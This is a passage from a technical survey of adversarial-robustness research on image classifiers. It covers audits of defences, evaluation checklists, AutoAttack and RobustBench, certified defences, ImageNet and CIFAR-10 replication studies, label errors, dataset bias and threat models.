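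Athalye and colleagues count the first six as fully circumvented and Defense-GAN as partly circumvented, because their attack on it succeeded only 45% of the time. The two defences that held up were both forms of adversarial training. The cascade version held up mainly because its inventors had tested it honestly and claimed little. Training with PGD kept accuracy above 70% against perturbations of the same size.

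Goodfellow helped invent thermometer encoding, which was based on his linearity argument. It replaces a pixel value with a row of ones and zeros (with ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000) to stop the network from responding linearly to small changes. The inventors also combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The audit reduced this to 30%, worse than adversarial training alone, because the network had trained against a weak attack and could not withstand a strong one.

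Random resizing failed because an attack only had to average over a sample of its random choices. Its inventors had considered an attack over many more of them and dismissed it as computationally impossible.

### Advice for people who test defences

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gave advice meant to prevent more such failures. Its contributors, including Mądry, Papernot and Goodfellow, were a mix of people who had built defences and people who had broken them.

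Evaluating a defence begins with the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. The threat model should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, an assumption from cryptography (Kerckhoffs' principle) that Barreno and colleagues had already adopted in 2006. A defender may still keep a small secret, as a cryptographer keeps a key, if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for each image meet these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output doesn't, because anyone who knows what an output should have been can work out the vector and subtract it.

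The rule also applies to attackers. If researchers claim that a defence withstands ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack that uses another kind of change may be interesting, but it doesn't refute the claim.

Most of the advice concerns adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Existing attacks with their usual settings aren't enough, because their inventors tuned them to earlier defences. Carlini and colleagues ask defenders to try as hard as they can to break their own defence once it is finished.

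They also list cheap checks for gradient masking, several of which come from the 2018 audit:

- An iterative attack should beat a single step.
- An attack with the gradient should beat one without it, on nearly every image as well as on average.
- A larger budget should never help the defender. With a very large one, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing.
- Doubling the number of steps should make no difference, or else the attack hadn't finished.

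The check with a large perturbation budget requires no knowledge of how the defence works. Mądry's group had pointed out that an attacker who can change each pixel by half of its range can turn any image uniformly grey. If measured accuracy remains high at that budget, the defence must be preventing the attack from finding changes that are known to exist.

Another item is that, when several attacks are used, an image should count as robust only if it survives all of them. If one attack fools the network on half of the images and a second fools it on the other half, robust accuracy against either attack alone is 50%. But an attacker can use either one on any image, so the correct figure is zero.

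Carlini and colleagues warned that their checklist was neither necessary nor sufficient and that blindly following it would probably do harm. A revised version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) shows the risk. An appendix answers the checklist point by point, but the entry for "state a precise threat model" mostly lists things the defence doesn't contain, such as a detector or a denoiser. It doesn't specify a perturbation budget or what the attacker knows.

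### Thirteen more defences

Testing did improve. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defence papers with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The researchers chose thirteen defences from recent leading conferences to illustrate different ideas, and broke every one, at least in part, within its stated threat model. Twelve of the thirteen teams behind the defences replied, and all twelve agreed that the attacks worked.

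This time the attackers needed no new techniques. The defences' inventors had generally run adaptive attacks, but had often copied them from attacks on older defences or set them up badly. One defence, which combined many binary classifiers with an error-correcting code, had claimed 57% accuracy at the usual perturbation budget. It also reported nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by half of its range, an impossible result that is a sign of masked gradients. Its implementation applied logarithms and exponentials that cancelled out on paper but ruined the gradient in computer arithmetic. Tramèr and colleagues removed these operations, changed the loss, restarted the attack several times, and reduced the accuracy to below 5%.

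One defence trained several networks to differ in their predictions. Tripling the attack's step size cut the defence's accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running the attack for 250 steps instead of 10 cut accuracy to 10%. More restarts and a second kind of attack brought it to zero. In another case, the inventors had written their own version of PGD and left out the sign function.

The first defence Tramèr and colleagues discuss masks gradients on purpose. Each layer keeps only its $k$ largest responses and sets the rest to zero, so even a tiny change to the image switches units on and off and makes the output jump. The exact gradient is therefore correct only in a very small region around the image. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging gradients over 20,000 random points in a wider region. Their attack reduced the defence's accuracy, when combined with adversarial training,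 from the reported 50.0% to 0.16%.

Three defences kept a substantial share of their accuracy:

| Defence (CIFAR-10, budget of 8 grey levels) | Claimed | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging the answers for blends with other images | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Deleting pixels at random and reconstructing the image | 50% | 32% |
| One adversarially trained detector per class | 55% | 37% |

All three defences included adversarial training, which probably accounts for most of their remaining accuracy. The network behind the first scored 42.5% without the defence, so the blending had added about one point at most. The second and third did worse than ordinary adversarial training would have. Somewhat surprisingly, a version of the second without adversarial training kept about 15% accuracy, and its classifier didn't fall below 10% even when attacked without the reconstruction step. Training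 on damaged and repaired images seems to have made it slightly robust, though far less so than its inventors had believed.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A careful adaptive attack can take an expert weeks, and by 2020 there were far more defences than experts willing to attack them. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack, a minimum test that anyone could run without choosing any settings.

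They traced many bad results to two weaknesses of standard PGD, one of which is its fixed step size. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of twice the budget so that it searches across the whole permitted region. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving.

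The other weakness is the usual loss, cross-entropy, whose gradient vanishes when the logits are very large, as defensive distillation had made them. Croce and Hein designed a loss that rescaling the logits cannot affect:

$$\text{DLR} = \frac{m - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, $m$ is the largest logit among the wrong classes, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. Multiplying every logit by 100 also multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by 100, so the value stays the same.

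AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. The first is Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, and the second is Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary, much as DeepFool does. The fourth, Square Attack, is included to catch masked gradients because it uses no gradient itself. It alters random square patches and keeps the changes that help the attack, using up to 5,000 queries per image.

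Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but two models, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. Some of these papers had tried to follow the 2019 advice.

*RobustBench* (2020) ranked defences using AutoAttack as a standard test. Its main rankings exclude models whose gradient with respect to the input is generally zero, models that classify using randomness, and models that run an optimisation loop inside the classifier. These categories are close to the three sources of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues had described. The rules leave out the defences that AutoAttack is most likely to overrate, and would have excluded most of the nine defences from 2018.

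By 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the table covered more than 120 models and listed the best known accuracy beside the AutoAttack figure, which allows for the discovery of better attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it the most widely used standard benchmark for adversarial robustness but objects that it includes no ordinarily trained models for comparison. Readers therefore can't see from the table how much a defence reduces clean accuracy. For the PGD-trained network of 2017, the reduction was about eight points.

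Tramèr and colleagues, whose audit appeared in the same year as AutoAttack, doubted that any automatic test could be enough. AutoAttack's developers had tested four of the thirteen defences in the audit. On two of them, AutoAttack only partly succeeded, while the hand-made attack broke the defence completely. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to detectors, because it tries to change the label without considering whether a detector would reject the result. Tramèr and colleagues stated the general problem as an informal theorem: for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but is not robust.

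In the toy example with rounding, three of AutoAttack's four components would fail because they follow the gradient, so the result would depend on Square Attack, which relies on queries. A defender could then add random noise to the output, which tends to confuse attacks of that kind. An attacker who had read the code would skip the rounding and average out the noise. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test. A low score is conclusive because the errors it finds are real, but a high score on an unusual defence means little until someone has tested that defence with an attack designed for it.

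### Defences with a proof

A certified defence avoids the problem by proving that no change within some distance can alter the network's answer, whatever the attack. Most early proofs worked only for small networks, but randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box and so works at any size. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues popularised the method. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the best possible guarantee for smoothing with Gaussian noise in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

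The method adds random Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$ to the image many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. If the top label has probability $p_a$ and the runner-up $p_b$, the answer can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_a) - \Phi^{-1}(p_b)\big)$$

as *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) states it. $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ about −1.28. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_a = 0.9$ and $p_b = 0.1$, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

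The proof relies on the large overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby images. When an attacker moves the image by a distance $d$, the noisy copies shift by the same distance, and a label that had probability $p$ keeps a probability of at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma)$. For $p = 0.9$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $d = 0.64$, this is $\Phi(1.28 - 1.28)$, or 50%, at which point another label could be equally probable. The proof doesn't use the network's gradients, so masking them has no effect on the guarantee. In practice the defender estimates the probabilities from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence, not certainty.

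With this method Cohen and colleagues certified 49% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet for ℓ2 changes smaller than 0.5. No other certified defence had worked on ImageNet. But the radius is small. A change of 0.5, spread evenly over a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each value by about a third of a grey level. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 grey levels produces an ℓ2 change of about 1.74, far outside the radius of 0.64 in the example. A larger $\sigma$ extends the radius but adds more noise to the image, so the network makes more mistakes. In 2020 Croce and Hein judged that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets.

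A certificate guarantees that the label won't change within the radius, but the label may have been wrong to begin with. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes a "Shadow Attack" by Amin Ghiasi and others that exploits this. The attack makes smooth changes to an image's colour and shading that are larger than the radius but still look natural, until the classifier is confidently wrong. The defence then issues a valid certificate for the wrong label.

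## From 2018: whether accuracy on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 measured recognition

While researchers argued over how to measure robust accuracy, few questioned clean accuracy. Papers on new architectures reported accuracy on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, and readers took a higher score to mean better recognition. From 2018, several groups tested that assumption. Critics argued that researchers had tuned their models to the test images, that the photographs didn't represent the visual world, and that many of the labels were wrong.

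If tuning to the test set explains the scores, some of the apparent progress in architecture was not real. If the photographs are unrepresentative, the progress applies to a narrower range of images than it seemed to. Wrong labels mostly make comparisons between the best models unreliable, because their scores are so close.

### Telling datasets apart

Complaints about the photographs in recognition datasets predate AlexNet. Torralba and Efros (2011) opened *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* with a game called "Name That Dataset". They took 1,000 images from each of twelve recognition datasets and trained a linear support vector machine to tell which dataset an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing, and was still improving as they added training images. Some datasets differed by design, since one collected street scenes and another single objects, but a classifier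 that saw only cropped cars from five datasets still named the right dataset 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 had mostly side views, ImageNet had many racing cars, and small objects often hid part of the car in LabelMe.

Torralba and Efros then trained a car classifier on each of six datasets and tested it on all six. The table gives average precision, which is 100% if the classifier ranks every picture with a car above every picture without one.

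| Training dataset | Tested on the same dataset | Average over the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 96.9% | 26.7% |
| MSRC | 68.4% | 26.8% |
| ImageNet | 57.4% | 34.4% |
| PASCAL VOC | 35.2% | 32.6% |
| LabelMe | 34.0% | 24.5% |
| SUN09 | 28.2% | 19.8% |
| Average | 53.4% | 27.5% |

Performance roughly halved when classifiers were tested on datasets other than the one they were trained on. These figures mix bias with difficulty, though, because a classifier whose own dataset has easy test pictures starts with a higher score and can lose more. For pictures of people, the classifier trained on ImageNet did better on the other datasets (33.9%) than on ImageNet (20.7%), since people in Caltech-101 and MSRC were very easy to spot. Testing the classifiers on the same pictures gives a fairer comparison. On ImageNet's cars, the classifier trained on ImageNet scored 57.4%, and those trained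 on other datasets averaged 29.4%.

Part of the problem was that a dataset's pictures without cars are only a small sample of everything that isn't a car, so a classifier may never have been trained on the things that would confuse it. When Torralba and Efros tested detectors on background pictures pooled from all six datasets, performance fell by about 20% for three of the datasets.

They also warned of "creeping overfitting", in which competitors gradually adapt their programs to the quirks of a test set that everybody reuses. Organisers can prevent this by changing the test set regularly, or by keeping its labels secret and limiting the number of attempts. ImageNet's organisers kept the test set's labels secret, but most papers reported accuracy on the validation set, whose labels were public.

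### New test sets for old benchmarks

To check for such overfitting, one needs new pictures of the same kind. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, collected some for CIFAR-10 and found that a broad range of deep networks lost 4 to 10 percentage points. The following year the same four researchers added ImageNet. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the difference between a model's error on the old test set $S$ and on the new one $S'$ into three parts:

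$$L_S - L_{S'} = \underbrace{(L_S - L_D)}_{\text{tuning}} + \underbrace{(L_D - L_{D'})}_{\text{different source}} + \underbrace{(L_{D'} - L_{S'})}_{\text{chance}}$$

$L_D$ is the model's error on an unlimited supply of images from the old source $D$, and $L_{D'}$ is its error on an unlimited supply from the new source $D'$. Chance is the easiest part to bound. With 10,000 test images, it changes the measured accuracy by at most about one percentage point in 95% of cases.

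CIFAR-10's pictures come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures filed under search keywords. The team traced every CIFAR-10 picture to its keyword and kept the 25 most common keywords for each class. They used keywords because the class names alone are a poor guide to the pictures. The most common keyword for "airplane", for example, is "stealth bomber". One member of the team then took the role of the student labellers of 2009, followed their written instructions, and picked about 9,000 candidates. Another took the role of the researchers and removed the doubtful ones. From the rest, the team drew about 2,000 pictures in the same keyword proportions as CIFAR-10 and removed near copies of anything already in it. They ran no classifier on the pictures until the new set was finished.

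For ImageNet, the team downloaded 208,145 candidate pictures from the photo site Flickr, mostly from the year after the 2012 release. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw grids of 48 pictures and ticked those that showed a given class, such as goldfish. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who ticked it is its selection frequency. The grids also included old validation pictures, so the same workers' answers gave selection frequencies for those too. For each class, the team then chose ten new pictures whose selection frequencies had a similar spread to those of the old ones. Finally, they checked all 10,000 by eye and replaced unsuitable ones, such as the museum models and statues that at one point made up about half of the great white sharks. This took 33 rounds.

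Every model did worse on the new pictures. The table shows some of them.

| Benchmark and model | Old accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet with 110 layers | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-10, weakest model (random filters) | 83.3% | 67.9% |
| ImageNet, best network | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet with 152 layers | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

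On ImageNet, accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best 2018 network's top-5 accuracy, the measure used in the contest, fell from 96% to 90%, between the scores of the 2013 and 2014 winners.

Recht and colleagues tested several simple explanations for the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10. About 8% of the old test pictures were near copies of training pictures, but these could explain less than one point of the drop. Retuning a network's training settings recovered half a point. Adding half of the new pictures to the training data barely improved accuracy on the other half. They also trained networks to tell new test pictures from old ones, a version of "Name That Dataset". The best network was right 53.1% of the time, barely better than chance. This wasn't a severe test, because the networks had only 3,200 training pictures, but the new set was evidently much closer to the old one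 than the datasets of 2011 were to each other.

### Why the ranking counts against tuning

The order of the models hardly changed. AlexNet came 64th on both ImageNet sets, and the best network on the old pictures came third on the new ones. A straight line predicts the new accuracy well from the old:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2\%$$

for ImageNet, and a line with slope 1.69 does the same for CIFAR-10.

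Tuning to the test set should have made newer models' lead shrink on fresh pictures. A researcher who tries a hundred settings and keeps the one that scores best on the test set is partly selecting for luck with those particular pictures. Later models build on the choices of earlier papers and add their own, so luck should account for more of their scores. Suppose an older network scores 75% and a newer one 80%. If the newer network's whole lead came from tuning, the two would tie on fresh pictures. The line instead predicts about 63% and 69%, so the newer network keeps its full lead.

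Recht and colleagues acknowledged that this argument can't exclude one form of overfitting. If reusing the test set had inflated every model's score by the same amount, the ranking and the slope would be the same. Ruling that out would take a second test set from the original collection, kept secret for years, and they knew of none. They also suggested two possible reasons why the expected overfitting hadn't appeared. Researchers may in effect have acted only on clear improvements, which limits how much they learn from a test set. Or networks trained in the same way on the same pictures may be too similar for anyone to select one that scores well by chance.

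The slope above 1 is easier to misread. It seems to mean that better networks also cope better with new pictures, and Recht and colleagues described it as robustness improving with accuracy. A toy model in their own paper suggests a duller explanation. Each picture has a difficulty, which follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and each network has a skill $s$. A network's accuracy is then

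$$\text{acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ turns a number of standard deviations back into a probability. If the new pictures are harder by a fixed amount, the number in the brackets falls equally for every network. A fall of 0.35 roughly fits the ImageNet results. It takes a network from 60% to 46%, from 80% to 69%, and from 95% to 90%. The better network loses fewer points although all three met the same increase in difficulty. The later networks' smaller drops could therefore follow from their accuracy alone. The argument against tuning still works, because a network that owed its score to luck would do worse than the curve predicts.

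### Noise in the choice of pictures

If tuning did not cause the drop in accuracy, the new images had to be harder in some way. Recht and colleagues made two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidates, using images that more workers had marked as matching their labels.

| New test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies matched to the old set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
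| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ten most-ticked pictures per class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Changing how correctly labelled pictures were chosen thus moved accuracy by 14 points, about the gap between the worst and best convolutional networks after AlexNet. Oddly, the networks did much worse on the matched pictures in the first row than on the old validation set, even though the old set's average frequency was 0.71, which suggests that the matched pictures were slightly clearer.

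Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the reason was the small number of workers. A frequency based on ten people is a noisy estimate, and what it implies about a picture depends on where the picture came from.

Suppose there are two kinds of picture. Workers tick a clear one 90% of the time and a doubtful one 50% of the time. ImageNet's makers had already filtered their pictures, so 80% of them are clear, but only 20% of the raw Flickr pool is. Now take pictures that exactly eight of ten workers ticked. A clear picture gets that result with probability 0.194 and a doubtful one with probability 0.044. Among such ImageNet pictures, the share of clear ones is

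$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.194}{0.8 \times 0.194 + 0.2 \times 0.044} \approx 95\%$$

For the Flickr pictures, where the shares of clear and doubtful pictures are swapped to 0.2 and 0.8, the probability that a picture with a reading of 0.8 is clear is about 52%. At that same reading, the true frequency averages 0.71 for the Flickr pictures and 0.88 for the other group. Someone who matches pictures by their readings therefore unknowingly replaces some clear pictures with doubtful ones.

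In a simplified model of their own, Engstrom and colleagues calculated how much of the old distribution survives such matching. With $n$ workers per picture, the new set is a mixture in which a share

$$\frac{n}{n + \alpha + \beta}$$

is distributed like ImageNet and the rest like the raw pool, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the spread of frequencies in that pool. With $\alpha = \beta = 2$ and ten workers, 29% of the new test set is effectively unfiltered.

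Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each picture. The old pictures averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the new set was less clear after all. (Both figures are higher than the original ones, probably because they admitted only workers with a good record.) They found the same effect in the original data. The drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points when they rebuilt the new test set using five workers' judgements per picture instead of ten.

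To estimate networks' accuracy on properly matched pictures, they reweighted the new set. Using the raw 40-worker frequencies cut the accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. A standard statistical correction for the remaining noise brought it to 4.6, and a fitted model of the true frequencies brought it to 3.6, give or take 1.5. They thought the rest might shrink further, because some workers tick pictures more readily than others and because the old pictures had passed two rounds of human selection and the new ones only one.

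The correction also lowered the slope from 1.13 to 1.01. A one-point gain on the old pictures now came with a gain of about one point on the new ones, so the best evidence against tuning was weaker but still held. The remaining 3.6 points could be partly due to tuning, which Engstrom and colleagues couldn't separate from other differences between the sets.

Their reply attributes the drop to the new pictures being less clear, in which case people might also find them harder. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), who included all four replication authors, tested this in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* by training five people to label pictures using all 1,000 classes. Each labelled 1,000 old and 1,000 new pictures in random order, and an answer counted if it named anything in the picture. Each person's scores on the two sets were within one point of each other. A standard ResNet-50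 fell from 84.2% to 75.7%, and even the best networks lost more than five points. All five people were co-authors, and three had reviewed labels for these pictures more than six months earlier, but the two who hadn't did just as well on the new set. In a smaller test by Recht and colleagues, nine students labelled the hardest 5% of the CIFAR-10 pictures and averaged 0.8 points better on the new ones.

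Selection frequency therefore accounts for most of the drop, but it measures something that troubles networks far more than it troubles a trained person.

### Damaged, difficult and unfamiliar pictures

The replication team had tried to change as little as possible, but other researchers changed the pictures on purpose to create a distribution shift, a difference between training data and later data that needs no attacker. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, snow and heavy compression, to the validation pictures at five strengths each. Unlike AutoAttack, it does not search for the worst damage to each picture. ResNet-50 made little more than half as many errors as AlexNet on clean pictures, but 77% as many on damaged ones. The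 damage added about as many errors to ResNet-50's total as to AlexNet's, so the better architecture had not made the network noticeably more robust to damage.

Recht and colleagues thought such tests interesting but different from their own, because the changes are artificial and obvious. ImageNet contains few pictures of falling snow, so it is not very surprising that snow lowers accuracy.

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), by Hendrycks and others, introduced ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs. The collectors kept only pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong, and a different network, DenseNet-121, then scored about 2% on them. This is good evidence that networks share their mistakes. Because of this selection, the result doesn't measure how common such pictures are.

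ObjectNet avoids this problem. Andrei Barbu and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers to photograph household objects in their own homes and told them which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. A chair might lie on its back in a bathroom, whereas people who post photographs on Flickr usually show chairs upright. The dataset contains 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which also appear in ImageNet. On those 113, networks scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. Because no network's errors influenced the choice of pictures, this drop strongly supports the charge that ImageNet is unrepresentative.

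ImageNet-C has one great convenience, which is that anyone can add noise to a picture, while photographing thousands of upturned chairs takes work. Rohan Taori and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, asked whether success with artificial changes predicts success with natural ones. They compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Accurate models do better on almost everything, so they measured what they called effective robustness:

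$$\rho = \text{acc}_{\text{new}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{old}})$$

where $\beta$ is the accuracy that the trend among ordinary models predicts. By the ImageNet line above, a network with 80% on the old pictures should get 68.6% on the new ones. If it gets 70%, its effective robustness is 1.4 points.

Robustness to artificial changes predicted little or nothing about robustness to natural ones. The main exceptions were some models trained on much larger and more varied data, and their advantage was small. Recht and colleagues had already found that the CIFAR-10 network Mądry's group trained against PGD fell almost exactly on the line through the ordinary networks, so its resistance to small worst-case changes gave it no advantage on new photographs.

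These findings cast more doubt on the absolute scores than on the comparisons between architectures. Recht and colleagues cite work by Simon Kornblith and others, who retrained ImageNet networks on other image collections and found that the better ImageNet networks usually did better there too. ImageNet scores were a poor forecast of how often a network would recognise a chair in somebody's bathroom, but a fairly good guide to which of two networks would recognise more chairs.

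### Wrong and arbitrary labels

ImageNet gives each picture one label, but many pictures fit several. A photograph of a desk may also show a screen, a keyboard and a mouse, which are all ImageNet classes, and a network that outputs "mouse" is marked wrong if the label is "desk". One validation picture labeled "picket fence" shows a groom and a woman in a gown in the foreground. Any African elephant with visible tusks also fits the class "tusker". Shankar and colleagues found more than one correct label for 18.2% of the validation pictures. Top-5 accuracy was meant to allow for this by accepting any of a network's five best guesses, but it can be too lenient. ImageNet has five turtle classes, so a network can list all five for any picture of a turtle and be marked correct without telling them apart.

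Three of the researchers reviewed 182,597 distinct predictions by 72 networks and marked each as right or wrong. Counting every valid answer raised the typical network's accuracy by 8.9 points, with few changes in the ranking. Scoring against the original labels had therefore understated most networks' accuracy.

The new labels also allowed a fairer comparison with people. Claims of superhuman accuracy on ImageNet had first appeared in early 2015. The five trained people beat the networks of that time by 3 to 9 points, and only the best networks of 2020 matched the best of the five. People made most of their errors on animals, especially the 118 breeds of dog. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, the best person scored over 99% on both old and new pictures, while the best network scored 95% on the old pictures and 89% on the new ones.

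Beyer and colleagues (2020) asked in *Are we done with ImageNet?* whether researchers had begun to overfit to the quirks of ImageNet's labelling procedure. They used a group of networks to propose labels for the validation images and had crowd workers judge the proposals. The gains of recently proposed networks were substantially smaller on these labels than on the original ones, which suggests that researchers had overfit to some extent.

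The 2019 replication could hardly have detected that kind of overfitting, because the team copied the original labelling procedure. If a Flickr search for "desk" returns a cluttered desk, the picture gets the label "desk" in both the old set and the new one. A network that has learned which object in a picture usually gets the ImageNet label will do well on both. The stable ranking that Shankar and colleagues found covers networks from AlexNet onwards, and it can hold over that range even if the last few gains in accuracy are partly illusory.

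In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller looked for outright mistakes in the labels of ten popular test sets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels and crowd workers checked them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in ImageNet's validation set, but only about half a percent in CIFAR-10. On the mislabelled pictures, smaller networks tended to give the corrected label more often than larger ones, perhaps because larger networks had reproduced systematic mistakes in the labels. If the share of mislabelled pictures in ImageNet were six percentage points higher, a ResNet with 18 layers would be more accurate than one with 50.

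A 6% label error rate is too small to account for the 22-point accuracy gap between AlexNet and the 152-layer ResNet, but it could change which of two networks ranks higher when both score around 90% and differ by half a point.

### Larger datasets and larger models

After 2012, researchers assembled far larger image collections from the web, and many hoped that their variety would reduce the bias that Torralba and Efros had described. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the "Name That Dataset" test with three of these collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. They trained a network on a million pictures from each, and it correctly identified the source of new pictures 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

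Memorisation can't explain this, since the test pictures were new. As a control, Liu and He drew several random samples from a single collection and treated them as separate datasets. A network could then tell them apart only by memorising individual pictures, and with enough pictures it couldn't do that either. On the actual datasets, the choice of architecture made little difference. AlexNet reached 77.8% accuracy, and a network with only 7,000 weights reached 72.4%. Modern collections may well be more varied than the old ones, but each still has features that identify it, and networks have become much better at detecting them.

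Web data did help with unfamiliar pictures. In 2021 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP, which learned from 400 million pictures with captions. It matched a ResNet-101's 76% accuracy on ImageNet without training on ImageNet's labelled pictures. On ObjectNet it scored 72% against the ResNet's 33%, and on ImageNet-A 77% against 3%. The ImageNet-A comparison overstates CLIP's advantage, because the pictures in that test were chosen for having fooled a close relative of the ResNet. Networks on the old trend line had not shown such a gap when their ImageNet scores were equal.

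CLIP differed from the ResNet in its data, architecture and training method, so the comparison doesn't show which of these mattered. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tried to separate the effects of data and model size across 36 vision models, whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. They tested the models with changes in colour and contrast, geometric masks, added objects, ImageNet-C, and ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions that removes much of the natural texture that many networks rely on. They call these attacks, but none of the changes was computed against a particular model. The score is the share of pictures that a model classified correctly before the change but gets wrong after it, so lower is better.

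Taken alone, ten times as much training data went with a score 3.16 points lower, and ten times as many weights with one 13.39 points lower. But large models usually have large training sets, and the correlation between the two was 0.59. Zimmerli and colleagues therefore fitted both at once:

$$\text{score} = 137.67 - 0.46 \log_{10}(\text{pictures}) - 12.53 \log_{10}(\text{weights})$$

The effect of data almost disappears. By this formula, a thousand times as many pictures would lower the score by only 1.4 points, while doubling the number of weights would lower it by 3.8.

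The formula describes 36 existing models that differ in many ways besides their training data, so it can't show what would happen if only the data changed. Among CLIP models with the same architecture, those trained on more data were almost always more robust. The quality of the data also seems to matter. The best model, the largest version of DINOv2, scored 10.3% after training on 142 million carefully selected pictures. Two SigLIP models of similar size nearly matched it after training on about 155 times as many pictures.

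Zimmerli and colleagues also asked six people to name objects behind a geometric mask. Their accuracy stayed above 93% at every mask strength, although each person saw only 25 pictures per strength. At the greatest strength, the best of the five models in that comparison had an accuracy of about 87%.

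## From 2018: whether tests with small perturbations measure security

Robust accuracy faced a similar challenge to clean accuracy. Many papers on defences opened by warning that attackers could make self-driving cars misread road signs or sneak malware past a detector, but then reported accuracy against tiny changes to randomly chosen pictures. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) questioned whether those measurements were relevant to the threats described. Goodfellow, a co-author, had done much to establish the test.

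Gilmer and colleagues worked out the rules shared by more than fifty papers, many of which never stated them clearly, and called them the standard rules. The attacker receives a picture drawn at random from the data, may change it by up to ε in some norm, and wins if the classifier gets the result wrong. The researchers knew of no applied work that had used these rules to secure a real system.

### What limits a real attacker

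To compare these rules with actual threats, Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by the constraints on what they can submit. The table gives one of their examples for each kind.

| Constraint on the input | Example | What the attacker may do |
|---|---|---|
| It must look identical to a given original | None found | Make only changes that nobody can see |
| It must keep the original's content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector | Crop the video, add a border or film a television screen |
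| It must not look suspicious | Getting a banned person past face-recognition cameras and guards | Wear any disguise that leaves the face mostly uncovered and looks real |
| It must deliver a payload | Sending spam or malware | Write the message or program from scratch |
| None | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face | Show the camera anything at all |

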